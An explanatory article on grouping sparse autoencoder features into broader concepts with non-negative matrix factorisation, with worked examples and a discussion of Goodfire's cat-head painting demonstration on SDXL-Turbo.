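# Grouping sparse autoencoder features into concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation

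## Background: features, concepts and the gap between them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network used to interpret a larger one. It represents the larger network's internal activations using a few features from a dictionary of thousands. These features are often narrower than the concepts a person would name. One way to group them into broader concepts is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which finds recurring combinations in a table of non-negative numbers.

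In *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire describes an SAE with 10,240 features that it trained on one layer of SDXL-Turbo, an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters. The model can draw a cat's head, but no single feature seemed to stand for a whole one. The paper instead lists nine narrower features, for such things as cat eyes or the fur around a cat's face. Anyone who wants to use these features to add a cat's head to a picture has to choose between the closest single feature and a mixture of several.

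### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input. The pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words) in a language model and patches of the image in SDXL-Turbo. The layer Goodfire chose, which determines the overall composition of the image, works on a grid of 16 by 16 patches, so one image gives 256 activations. Each activation has 1,280 entries, and the SAE has eight times as many features.

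Reading an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time works for some neurons and fails for many others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite the neuron contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtler property that all of these share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called "polysemantic", and they make a network's computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

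The usual explanation is superposition. On this view, a network encodes more things than it has neurons, so it gives each one a direction in the space of activations (a particular combination of neurons) instead of its own neuron. A space of 1,280 dimensions has room for only 1,280 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and these interfere with each other only a little. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It cites a proof of concept by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for everything it encodes, and it lists representations that do not look like straight directions. SAEs still rely on the simpler picture, in which an activation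 is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large set.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into feature values, and the decoder turns the feature values back into an approximate activation:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, with $n$ entries, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The vector $z$ holds one value for each of the $m$ features in the dictionary, where $m$ is usually several times $n$. The SAE learns the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most values to zero and leaves none negative. A feature is active when its value is above zero.

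Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ belongs to one feature and is that feature's decoder direction, $d_i$. Written out, the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

So the encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the activation when it is.

In the standard version, training adjusts the learned numbers to make the following loss as small as possible over a large set of activations:

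$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values multiplied by $\lambda$, a constant that the researcher picks. Penalising the number of active features would be preferable, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

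Penalising the sum has side effects. An SAE could halve every feature value and double the length of every decoder direction, which would lower the penalty without increasing sparsity. Designers typically prevent this by fixing each decoder direction at length one, as Barez and colleagues explain. The penalty still lowers the values of features that should be strongly active.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation, sets the rest to zero and trains on the reconstruction loss alone. The researcher therefore sets the number of active features directly. They found that this version reconstructed activations better than the penalised one at the same level of sparsity, and that the advantage grew with scale. Their code also clips negative values to zero, though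 they say the $k$ largest are almost always positive. The feature values can therefore be used in NMF, which accepts only tables without negative entries, whereas raw activations generally include negative values.

A fixed $k$ gives a patch of empty sky as many features as a patch full of detail. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed to share the allowance out across a batch, the group of activations that the SAE processes together in training. With $B$ activations in the batch, BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest values wherever they fall. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and that the batch has two patches:

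| Patch | Values before selection | Top-k keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 3.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.5, 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Cat's face | 6, 5, 4, 1 | 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 |

Both methods keep four values in all, but BatchTopK spends three of them on the cat.

After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the competition with a fixed threshold, so that the features of one image don't depend on the other images in the batch. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest surviving value over a number of batches. In their tests on language models, the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others, and reconstruction improved over plain top-k. They did not test directly whether people could interpret the features as easily, and expected so only because the two designs are so similar. The method remains in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*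 (2026) applies it to every SAE in the paper, explicitly clipping negative values first.

Goodfire's SAE is a BatchTopK model with $k = 10$, which gave the best results of the values the company tried, from 10 to 48. A patch therefore has about ten active features on average, or one in a thousand of the features in the dictionary. A whole image has hundreds of different active features.

### Features and concepts

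"Feature" has more than one meaning in this literature. Barez and colleagues use it for any structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept and causally affects how the model expresses that concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it more narrowly for one of the numerical values that represent an input, which in an SAE means one entry of the dictionary. They define a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have, such as showing a cat's head, and specify it with a description in ordinary language. They call a feature interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept.

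The question about the cat's head makes sense only under the narrower definition, which treats a feature as an entry in a dictionary. We can then check whether features match concepts. A feature may correspond to nothing that a person would name, and a concept may have no feature that represents it alone. If a feature is instead defined as the thing that goes with a concept, it makes little sense to ask whether the two match.

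There is no strong reason to expect features to match concepts perfectly, because neither term of the training loss refers to concepts. The loss rewards faithful reconstruction from few active features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own entry. It would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature at a time, but reveal nothing about how the model organises what it represents. Real dictionaries are far from that limit, but they show a milder form of the same tendency in the well-known phenomenon of feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones.

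It is also easy to overestimate how well a feature matches a concept. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responds at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave the explanation "stop" a high score because it covers every case in which the unit is active, and the test gave little weight to all the other uses of "stop", where the unit is inactive. Similarly, a feature labelled "cat" may respond to only one kind of cat picture.

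Still, it is not rare for a single feature to match a concept. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each answer. Larger dictionaries generally did better. They add that such a test assumes a lot about which features are natural to look for.

### Steering with one feature or with several

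Steering means changing a model's output by intervening on its activations while it runs. To steer with one feature, one adds its decoder direction to the activation, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

The model then continues from $x'$ in place of the original activation. A variant sets the feature to a chosen value $c$, which amounts to adding $(c - z_i)\,d_i$. In an image model, the direction can be added to only some patches. *D-Scope* (2026) applies the same basic method to diffusion transformers, a newer kind of image generator. It selects a feature by examining the patches on which that feature is most active, then adapts its decoder direction for the intervention.

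To steer with a blend, one adds a weighted sum of directions:

$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

The $w_i$ are the feature weights, most of which are zero or close to it. NMF supplies such weights in components called factors. Each factor is a list of non-negative feature weights, so it can add features together but not subtract them.

The alternative is to use the top feature alone, which can mean the feature with the largest weight in a factor or the single feature a researcher has picked to represent the concept. This is the case of the formula where one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so a blend with ideal weights can never do worse than the top feature. It is still an open question whether the weights NMF finds in practice do better, and by how much.

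Two decoder directions of length one, at right angles and each with a weight of 1, add up to a vector of length 1.41. At the same $\alpha$, the blend therefore pushes the activation about 40 per cent further than either feature alone. An experiment must match the two for size to show whether a stronger effect from the blend comes from the mixture or from the bigger push.

A single feature can steer a language model well, but the broader record is poorer. Peng and colleagues describe a model that Anthropic altered through one direction so that it brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. They also review a test in which Wu and colleagues (2025) took the feature that best predicted whether a text contained a given concept, increased its value, and had a language model judge whether the output was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning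 both worked better. However, the feature that best detects a concept may not be the best at producing it, and the test leaves open how well a blend of features would have done.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested something close to a blend of features for detecting concepts. They trained classifiers on an SAE's feature values for 113 tasks, and these did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. Peng and colleagues, who also discuss this work, suggest that the SAE's reconstruction has already lost some of the information, which combining features cannot recover.

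Successful steering is only limited evidence of how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may affect several features at once, or produce the desired output by a route that the model does not normally take. A blend can therefore be useful for producing cats' heads even if the model does not represent them as that blend.

Several kinds of evidence can help in choosing between the top feature and a blend. In Goodfire's published demonstration, a blend painted a cat's head and its top feature alone did not. This shows that the difference can be large, but one pair of images cannot show how often. Theory can predict when training should leave a concept without its own feature. Researchers can also observe trained SAEs to learn which features are active on the same patch or token. NMF relies on this co-activation, but co-activation does not guarantee that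 adding the features together will have the desired effect. Testing the effect requires controlled steering experiments that keep the size of the push equal. Other methods learn groups of features during training, and if those groups turn out better, there is less reason to run NMF on a finished dictionary.

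## How the factorisation works, with a worked example

NMF starts from a table of feature values. Each row is a patch of an image (or a token of a text), each column is a feature of the SAE, and each entry is the value of that feature on that patch. For $p$ patches and $m$ features, this is a matrix $V$ with $p$ rows and $m$ columns. NMF approximates it by the product of two smaller matrices:

$$V \approx WH$$

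The researcher chooses the number of factors, $r$. $W$ has $p$ rows and $r$ columns, and its entries are the factor strengths, which measure how strongly each factor is present in each patch. $H$ has $r$ rows and $m$ columns. Each row of $H$ is one factor, and its entries are the feature weights. No entry of $W$ or $H$ may be negative. (The letter $W$ is standard in NMF and is unrelated to the SAE's matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$.) To steer with a factor, the researcher uses its row of $H$ as the weights $w_i$ of the blend.

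Take an SAE with only five features: cat eyes, face fur, face close-up, grass and green. Suppose that an image contains two recurring combinations of them, a cat factor with feature weights (3, 2, 2, 0, 0) and a grass factor with feature weights (0, 0, 0, 5, 1). Four patches contain the two factors in different strengths:

| Patch | Cat strength | Grass strength | Cat eyes | Face fur | Face close-up | Grass | Green |
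|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The two strength columns are $W$ and the five feature columns are $V$. Patch 4, where the cat is in the grass, is the cat factor plus the grass factor. NMF does this calculation in reverse, starting with only the five feature columns and finding both the strengths and the factors.

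### Finding the factors

The usual objective is to make the squared error, summed over every cell of the table, as small as possible:

$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,j} \big(V_{ij} - (WH)_{ij}\big)^2$$

Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a simple way to reduce it. One starts from positive numbers and alternates between two updates:

$$H_{kj} \leftarrow H_{kj}\,\frac{(W^\top V)_{kj}}{(W^\top W H)_{kj}}, \qquad W_{ik} \leftarrow W_{ik}\,\frac{(V H^\top)_{ik}}{(W H H^\top)_{ik}}$$

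Lee and Seung put the data in columns instead of rows, but the updates have the same form. The numerator of each fraction uses the real table $V$, and the denominator uses the current approximation $WH$. If the approximation is too low in the cells that an entry affects, the fraction is above 1 and the entry grows. If the approximation is too high there, the fraction is below 1 and the entry shrinks. When the fit is perfect, every fraction equals 1 and the entries stay the same.

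The fractions contain only sums and products of non-negative numbers, so multiplying by them can never turn an entry negative. Ordinary gradient descent adds or subtracts a step, which can push an entry below zero. Lee and Seung show that their rule is gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry, chosen so that the update becomes a multiplication. They also prove that the error never rises, even though the steps are not small.

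In the example, suppose that $W$ already holds the right strengths and that every entry of $H$ starts at 1. The first update changes the cat factor to (2.57, 1.71, 1.71, 0.71, 0.14) and the grass factor to (1, 0.67, 0.67, 3.33, 0.67), and the squared error falls from 70 to 10.7. The second update reduces the weight of grass in the cat factor from 0.71 to 0.47. This weight keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it, because each update multiplies it by a positive number. An entry that starts at exactly zero stays there, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

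In practice, $W$ is also unknown, and the starting numbers must differ between factors. If two factors start with the same weights and strengths, every update changes them in the same way and they never separate. Overcomplete is a software library for factorising network activations. Its documentation, the Kempner Institute's *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)*, describes two common choices of starting numbers, which are random numbers and numbers derived from a different factorisation of the table. According to the documentation, the library offers the multiplicative updates as an option but uses a different solver by default, because that solver usually reconstructs the table better.

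Squared error treats the mismatch between $V$ and $WH$ as Gaussian noise. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) considers this doubtful for sparse tables, such as word counts in documents. A table of SAE features is also very sparse. An obvious alternative to try is a generalised form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which Lee and Seung provide similar updates.

### Why non-negative numbers give parts

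A factorisation that allows negative numbers can fit the same table just as well and be much harder to read. The best-known one is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the smallest possible squared error for any number of components. Applied to the four patches, it reproduces them exactly with two components. Up to scale, these are:

$$(3,\ 2,\ 2,\ 1.5,\ 0.3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (-1.4,\ -0.9,\ -0.9,\ 5,\ 1)$$

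So the SVD components are "cat with some grass" and "grass minus some cat", because they must be at right angles and can cancel each other. NMF factors can't cancel each other, so any grass in the cat factor would also be added to patches 1 and 2, which have none.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, credit this property with making NMF popular. Chemists and geoscientists were already using similar methods in the 1990s. In 1999, Lee and Seung showed in *Nature* that NMF could break pictures of faces into recognisable parts such as noses, ears and eyes. Fu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 13,232 face images with 49 factors and also obtained parts of faces. When NMF is applied to a table of words and documents, the factors are topics, and each document is a weighted combination of several topics. The use with SAEs is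 similar, with patches in place of documents and features in place of words.

Olah and colleagues applied NMF to activations inside a neural network in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They were building interfaces for InceptionV1, which they call GoogLeNet, and wanted to reduce the information to something "human-scale". A single image produces tens of thousands of neuron values in one layer, and even the hundreds of channels (a channel is one detector applied at every position) could overwhelm a user. They arranged the values as a table of positions and channels, much like $V$, and used NMF to reduce it to a small set of groups. Goodfire says this work inspired its own factors, which use SAE features instead of channels.

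*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that any grouping loses information, and that NMF loses more than a factorisation with the same number of groups and no restriction on signs. Olah and colleagues preferred NMF because its groups seemed to them more independent and more meaningful, but they didn't measure either property.

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) later measured part of this trade-off. They compared NMF with principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of the SVD, and with k-means clustering, which assigns each input to exactly one group. They applied all three to a late layer of three image classifiers, using 16,000 images for each of ten classes. On the classifier ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for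 k-means. They also extracted concepts from different subsets of the images and checked how similar the results were. On this measure, where lower is better, PCA scored 0.38, NMF 0.14 and k-means 0.08. NMF therefore reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as PCA and was much more consistent. However, the inputs were the classifiers' activations, so the figures may not carry over to SAE features.

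### Why SAE features suit NMF and raw activations often do not

NMF suited GoogLeNet's neurons because the network sets negative values to zero, but the activations researchers usually give to an SAE can be negative. If an entry of $V$ is −2, the closest $WH$ can get is 0, because neither $W$ nor $H$ can contain negative values. Barez and colleagues therefore consider classical NMF unsuitable for such activations, and warn that preprocessing them to remove the negative values may distort their structure. Most work on raw activations instead uses semi-NMF, which allows negative values in one of the two matrices.

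Adding a large enough constant to every entry would make the table non-negative, but it would also remove most of the zeros, which keep the factors separate. If the grass values in patches 1 and 2 were not zero, those patches would not show that the cat can occur without grass.

SAE feature values avoid both problems because none are negative and most are exactly zero. The decoder directions can still have negative entries, so a combination of features can lower the values of some neurons and raise others.

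### How much the top feature leaves out

Each factor has a direction in activation space, the weighted sum of its features' decoder directions:

$$f_k = \sum_j H_{kj}\, d_j$$

We can now compare $f_k$ with the decoder direction of its top feature. Assume first that the decoder directions are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is at right angles to the others. The squared length of $f_k$ is then the sum of the squared feature weights. For the cat factor, this is 9 + 4 + 4 = 17, of which 9 comes from cat eyes, its top feature. For the grass factor, it is 25 + 1 = 26, of which 25 comes from grass.

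| | Cat factor | Grass factor |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length kept by the top feature | 9/17 (53%) | 25/26 (96%) |
| Cosine between top feature and factor | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Effective number of features | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The cosine is the square root of the share kept. It measures how closely the two directions agree, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. The cat eyes feature is about 43 degrees from the cat factor, while the grass feature is only 11 degrees from the grass factor. So in activation space, the top feature is nearly as good as the blend for grass, but much worse for the cat.

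The last row of the table measures how widely a factor spreads its weights. Divide each feature weight by the factor's total to get its share, $q_j$, and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j\Big)$$

A factor with a single feature has an effective number of 1, and a factor with ten equal weights has an effective number of 10. The cat factor's shares are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, which are almost equal, so its effective number is close to 3. Goodfire makes the same distinction qualitatively, describing many of its factors as having one dominant feature and others as a "more entropic" blend.

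The top feature can be a good substitute for the blend even when the effective number is high. A factor with one weight of 10 and a hundred weights of 0.5 has an effective number of about 73, because the small weights add up to five times the large one. But the small weights contribute little once squared, so with orthonormal directions the top feature still keeps 80 per cent of the squared length. The cosine is therefore the better guide to whether one feature can replace the blend.

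Orthonormal directions are an idealisation, because an SAE usually has more features than the activation space has dimensions. Suppose that the three cat features overlap, with the same cosine $c$ between each pair. The cosine between the top feature and the cat factor becomes:

$$\frac{3 + 4c}{\sqrt{17 + 32c}}$$

With $c = 0.5$, the cosine is 0.87, and the best multiple of the cat-eyes direction accounts for 76 per cent of the factor's squared length instead of 53 per cent. Moving along the cat-eyes direction then also moves partly along the face-fur and face-close-up directions. With $c = -0.25$, the features partly oppose each other, so the cosine falls to 0.67 and the share of squared length to 44 per cent. The effective number is 2.9 in both cases because it depends only on the weights.

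A comparison between a factor and its top feature should therefore use the SAE's actual decoder directions. If these differ in length, it also makes sense to multiply each column of $V$ by the length of its direction before running NMF. Otherwise, a feature with small values and a long direction will look less important than it is.

These figures don't measure the effect on the final picture, because the rest of the network can respond strongly to a small part of the activation or ignore a large one. They do suggest that replacing the blend with the top feature should matter more for factors like the cat than for factors like the grass, which an experiment could test.

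### Scale and uniqueness

The product $WH$ does not fix the scale of a factor. We can double the cat factor to (6, 4, 4, 0, 0), halve its strengths to 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and get the same table. A factor strength of 2 therefore has no fixed meaning until we set the scale, for instance by scaling each factor's direction to length one. The scale does not affect the cosines and effective numbers above, but a steering experiment that takes strengths straight from $W$ could easily push harder with one factor than with another.

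A more serious ambiguity can mix the factors. As Fu and colleagues explain, for any invertible matrix $Q$ with $r$ rows and columns:

$$WH = (WQ)(Q^{-1}H)$$

Without restrictions, every solution therefore has infinitely many alternatives that fit equally well. Requiring non-negative entries rules out most choices of $Q$. Choices that only reorder or rescale the factors always remain, but they are harmless. Whether others remain depends on the data.

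In the four patches, none do. Patches 1 and 2 contain only the cat and patch 3 contains only grass, and these "pure" patches pin the factors down. Now remove them, and keep only patches with strengths (1, 1) and (2, 1):

| Cat strength | Grass strength | Cat eyes | Face fur | Face close-up | Grass | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

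The original factors still reproduce this table perfectly, but so do the two rows themselves. If we use (3, 2, 2, 5, 1) and (6, 4, 4, 5, 1) as the factors, each patch has strength 1 in its own factor and 0 in the other. The factors now mean "cat on grass" and "more cat on grass". Infinitely many pairs of factors in between also give zero squared error, so we can't use the error to choose among them.

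The alternative factors also change the comparison with the top feature. With orthonormal directions, the top feature of "cat on grass" is grass. The top feature of "more cat on grass" is cat eyes, but it keeps only 38 per cent of the squared length, compared with 53 per cent before, and the effective number rises from 2.9 to 4.5. A single feature can therefore look like a poor substitute for the factor because the factor mixes two concepts.

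*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea of a pure patch to the "pure-pixel" assumption in hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths for every pixel to identify materials on the ground. Under this assumption, each material has at least one pixel that contains nothing else. In the notation used here, each factor has at least one row of $W$ where only that factor's strength is above zero.

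Whether the factorisation is unique depends on zeros in both matrices, so a pure patch for each factor is not enough. For example, if there are two features and the factors (3, 1) and (1, 3) each have a pure patch, the factors (1, 0) and (0, 1) also fit those patches exactly. The cat and grass factors are not ambiguous in this way because each has features that the other lacks.

In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden worked out an early set of conditions. They showed that there are many different solutions if every entry of the table is above zero, as in the two mixed patches. They also proved that NMF finds the true parts in a family of images where each part has a pixel that no other part uses and the parts appear in every possible combination.

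To test this, they drew 256 images of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions. But the figure's torso was the same in every image, which broke the conditions, and traces of it appeared in several factors. An SAE feature that is active on every patch could likewise appear in several factors.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) says that most data sets do not have the purity these conditions require in both matrices. A weaker condition requires only that the rows be spread widely enough, and *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that a sparse matrix typically meets it while a dense one often does not. This is encouraging for SAE features, since few are active on any patch and many objects occupy only part of an image. It is less encouraging for two things that always occur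 together, such as a cat's head and its whiskers. These theorems also assume that $WH$ equals $V$ exactly, whereas a handful of factors can only approximate a real table.

### Starting points and the number of factors

Even when there is one best solution, the algorithm may not find it. The squared error is convex in $W$ alone and in $H$ alone, so with either one fixed, every local minimum is also a global minimum. It is not convex in both together, so Lee and Seung claimed only that the updates reach a local minimum. Even that claim was too strong. Every local minimum must be a stationary point, and Lin points out in *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that showing the error never rises is not enough to prove that the updates reach a stationary point.

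A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. Finding the best NMF was already known to be NP-hard in general, so no fast method can solve every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Vandaele (2026) proved in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that this holds even with only two factors. These results concern the worst case, and many tables may be easy. Still, a factor from a single run could partly depend on the random numbers it started from. A simple precaution is to run NMF from several starts and check whether the factor returns.

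The number of factors can change the result as much as the starting values can. With one factor, the best fit to the four patches is (3, 2, 2, 1.5, 0.3), which mixes the two concepts and accounts for 71 per cent of the table's squared total. Two factors account for all of it. With three, NMF could keep the grass factor and split the cat factor into (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0, 0), which also fits perfectly. The cat eyes feature would then make up 100 per cent of its own factor. With five factors, each could be a single feature, leaving no blends of features to study.

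So the effective number of features partly reflects the researcher's choice of $r$. The error alone can't determine the best $r$, because the lowest achievable error never rises as $r$ grows. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) proposes measuring how sensitive the remaining error is to the starting point. It also warns that factors may not correspond to known categories even when $r$ equals the number of categories. Goodfire chose a range of three to eight because it gave the most intuitive parts to paint with. That is a reasonable way to choose $r$ for an art tool, but it is weak support for a claim about how the model works.

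### Does a sparse table have a few common patterns?

NMF with a few factors works well only if a few patterns account for most of the table, which means the table should be close to low-rank. A table's rank is the smallest number of patterns whose weighted sums reproduce every row, where both patterns and weights can be negative. There is good reason to doubt that a table of SAE feature values is close to low-rank. When someone informally proposed applying an SVD to such a table, a commenter objected that it is very sparse, and that sparse tables are often not low-rank. The commenter also expected the SVD's components to be dense and hard to interpret, and suggested a method that exploits the sparse, positive entries.

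NMF partly follows that suggestion, but it does not resolve the point about rank. Two tables with the same proportion of zeros can have very different ranks. Suppose each has 256 patches and 10,240 features, with exactly ten active features per patch, all with the value 1. In the first table, half of the patches share one set of ten features and the other half share a different set, so two factors reproduce it perfectly. In the second, no two patches share an active feature, so the rank is 256 and eight factors can account for at most 8/256 of the squared total, or about 3 per cent.

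Sparsity is therefore not evidence for or against low rank, and the objection is correct that low rank needs its own evidence. The two tables differ in co-activation. To measure co-activation in a real table, one can shuffle each column separately, which keeps every feature's values but breaks the links between features, and then check how much worse NMF fits. If the fit hardly changes, the factors mostly summarise individual features.

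Low rank is more plausible for one image than for a large collection, because an image usually contains only a few things and neighbouring patches tend to be similar. Olah and colleagues calculated new groups for every image, and say that reusing one image's groups on another would not be effective. Goodfire also runs NMF separately on each image. This makes a good fit easier to achieve, but a "cat head" factor found this way summarises the cat in one picture, and a different cat may produce different feature weights.

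Even within one image, features that belong together may not activate on the same patch. If the cat is large enough for its eyes and fur to fall on separate patches, the features for cat eyes and face fur may never be active together. With enough factors, NMF can then put them in separate factors, although a person would say both belong to the cat's head.

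## The published demonstration: painting a cat's head

The cat's head comes from Paint With Ember, an image tool that Goodfire released in May 2025 together with the SAE behind it. The user paints on a canvas with a palette of concepts, such as "galloping horse" or "grassy field", instead of writing a prompt as in most image generators. When the user paints a concept onto an area, the tool changes the image model's activations in that part of the picture. The concepts in the palette are NMF factors, though the user can also paint with a single SAE feature.

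### The image model and the layer

SDXL-Turbo is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. It needs only one to four steps, so the picture can change almost as fast as the user paints. The network that removes the noise first shrinks the picture to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. Goodfire chose a layer in the shrinking part, a block called down.2.1. The block updates each of the 256 patches using information from the other patches and the prompt.

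Goodfire chose this block because the model settles the main elements of the foreground and background there. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had already trained SAEs on the four blocks they found to affect the image most. They proposed, as a preliminary hypothesis, that down.2.1 decides the composition and later blocks add details, colours and textures. This matched what they saw when they changed features by hand, but they were surprised that their procedure rarely selected features from down.2.1 in their benchmark of image edits. Each edit moved features between two images that started from the same noise and had nearly the same prompt, such as a cute pig and a cute bunny. The two images probably had similar compositions already, so this block would have had little to change.

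### The features Goodfire found

Goodfire tried dictionaries 4 to 16 times the size of an activation (5,120 to 20,480 features). It chose 8 times and $k = 10$, partly by eye and partly from unpublished measurements. Reconstruction alone would have favoured larger values of both, since Surkov and colleagues found that it kept improving as $k$ and the dictionary grew. Their best SAEs used $k = 160$.

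Dictionary size could affect whether a cat's head gets its own feature, because larger dictionaries tend to split features into narrower ones. Goodfire's sweep included smaller dictionaries, but the company does not say whether any had a feature for a whole cat's head.

To find out what each feature does, Goodfire gave SDXL-Turbo an empty prompt and steered it with that feature alone. It made three pictures per feature, each from different random noise, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a label for them. This method of previewing features came from *Unboxing SDXL Turbo* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), which also shows that one feature from down.2.1 can be enough to produce a meaningful image.

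Goodfire found specific features for Munch's "The Scream", the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear, although it had expected only general features this early in the network. When a prompt names a particular person, for example, the block uses general human-face features, and later layers add the likeness. Goodfire suggests that a few things are distinctive or common enough in the training data to get their own feature. This SAE therefore doesn't always break things into parts, so the lack of a feature for a whole cat's head needs a more specific explanation.

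Other features represent actions. When Goodfire painted a "squaring up to fight" feature between two animals, the animals turned to face each other and bared their teeth. A feature for holding one's face in distress made a monkey put its paws to its face and a Minecraft figure do the same with its block arms. A feature's effect therefore depends on what else is in the picture. So although the blend of features used for the cat's head is a simple sum in activation space, its effect on the picture need not be the sum of the features' separate effects.

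### From one picture to a few factors

Goodfire's pipeline has five steps:

1. SDXL-Turbo generates an image, and the SAE encodes its 256 activations at down.2.1. The result is a table $V$ with 256 rows and 10,240 columns, of which about 2,560 entries are above zero.
2. Goodfire removes the features that encode position.
3. It fits NMF to what remains, usually with three to eight factors.
4. It restores the positional features and uses the fitted factors to transform the full table.
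5. A language model that can also read images gives each factor a label.

In one of Goodfire's examples, the pipeline divides a picture into three factors labelled "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". These factors are specific to that picture, whereas the SAE's features are the same for every image.

The second step is needed because SDXL-Turbo has no built-in signal for a patch's position and seems to have learned its own grid. Goodfire found one feature that is active only in the four corners of an image (number 770) and another along the top border (number 6214). If these features stay in the table, they often take up whole NMF factors, of which there are only three to eight, and the user gets stripes along the edges of the picture instead of things to paint.

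Goodfire restores the positional features afterwards and reports that its approach did not noticeably affect the output image. The mathematics may explain why. The simplest way to remove a feature is to set its column of $V$ to zero. NMF then gives the feature a weight of zero in every factor, so its column of $WH$ is zero whatever the factor strengths are. Restoring the real values therefore adds a fixed amount to the squared error and leaves the best strengths unchanged. If this is how Goodfire removes them, the fourth step changes nothing, and the factors contain none of the positional features that Goodfire identified. This would help with painting, because copying a cat from the top of one picture to the bottom of another would not also copy a "top border" feature.

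### Painting as an edit to the factorisation

Every tool on the canvas edits either the factor strengths in $W$, which Goodfire arranges as a 16 by 16 grid for each factor, or the feature weights in $H$. In the earlier four-patch example, with its cat factor (3, 2, 2, 0, 0) and grass factor (0, 0, 0, 5, 1), the tools work as follows:

| Tool | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | Set a factor's strength in some patches ($W$) | Painting the cat at strength 2 on patch 3 changes its features from (0, 0, 0, 5, 1) to (6, 4, 4, 5, 1) |
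| Drag | Move strengths to other patches ($W$) | Dragging the cat from patch 1 to patch 3 gives patch 3 the same values and leaves patch 1 empty |
| Erase | Set strengths to zero ($W$) | Erasing the cat from patch 4 leaves (0, 0, 0, 5, 1) |
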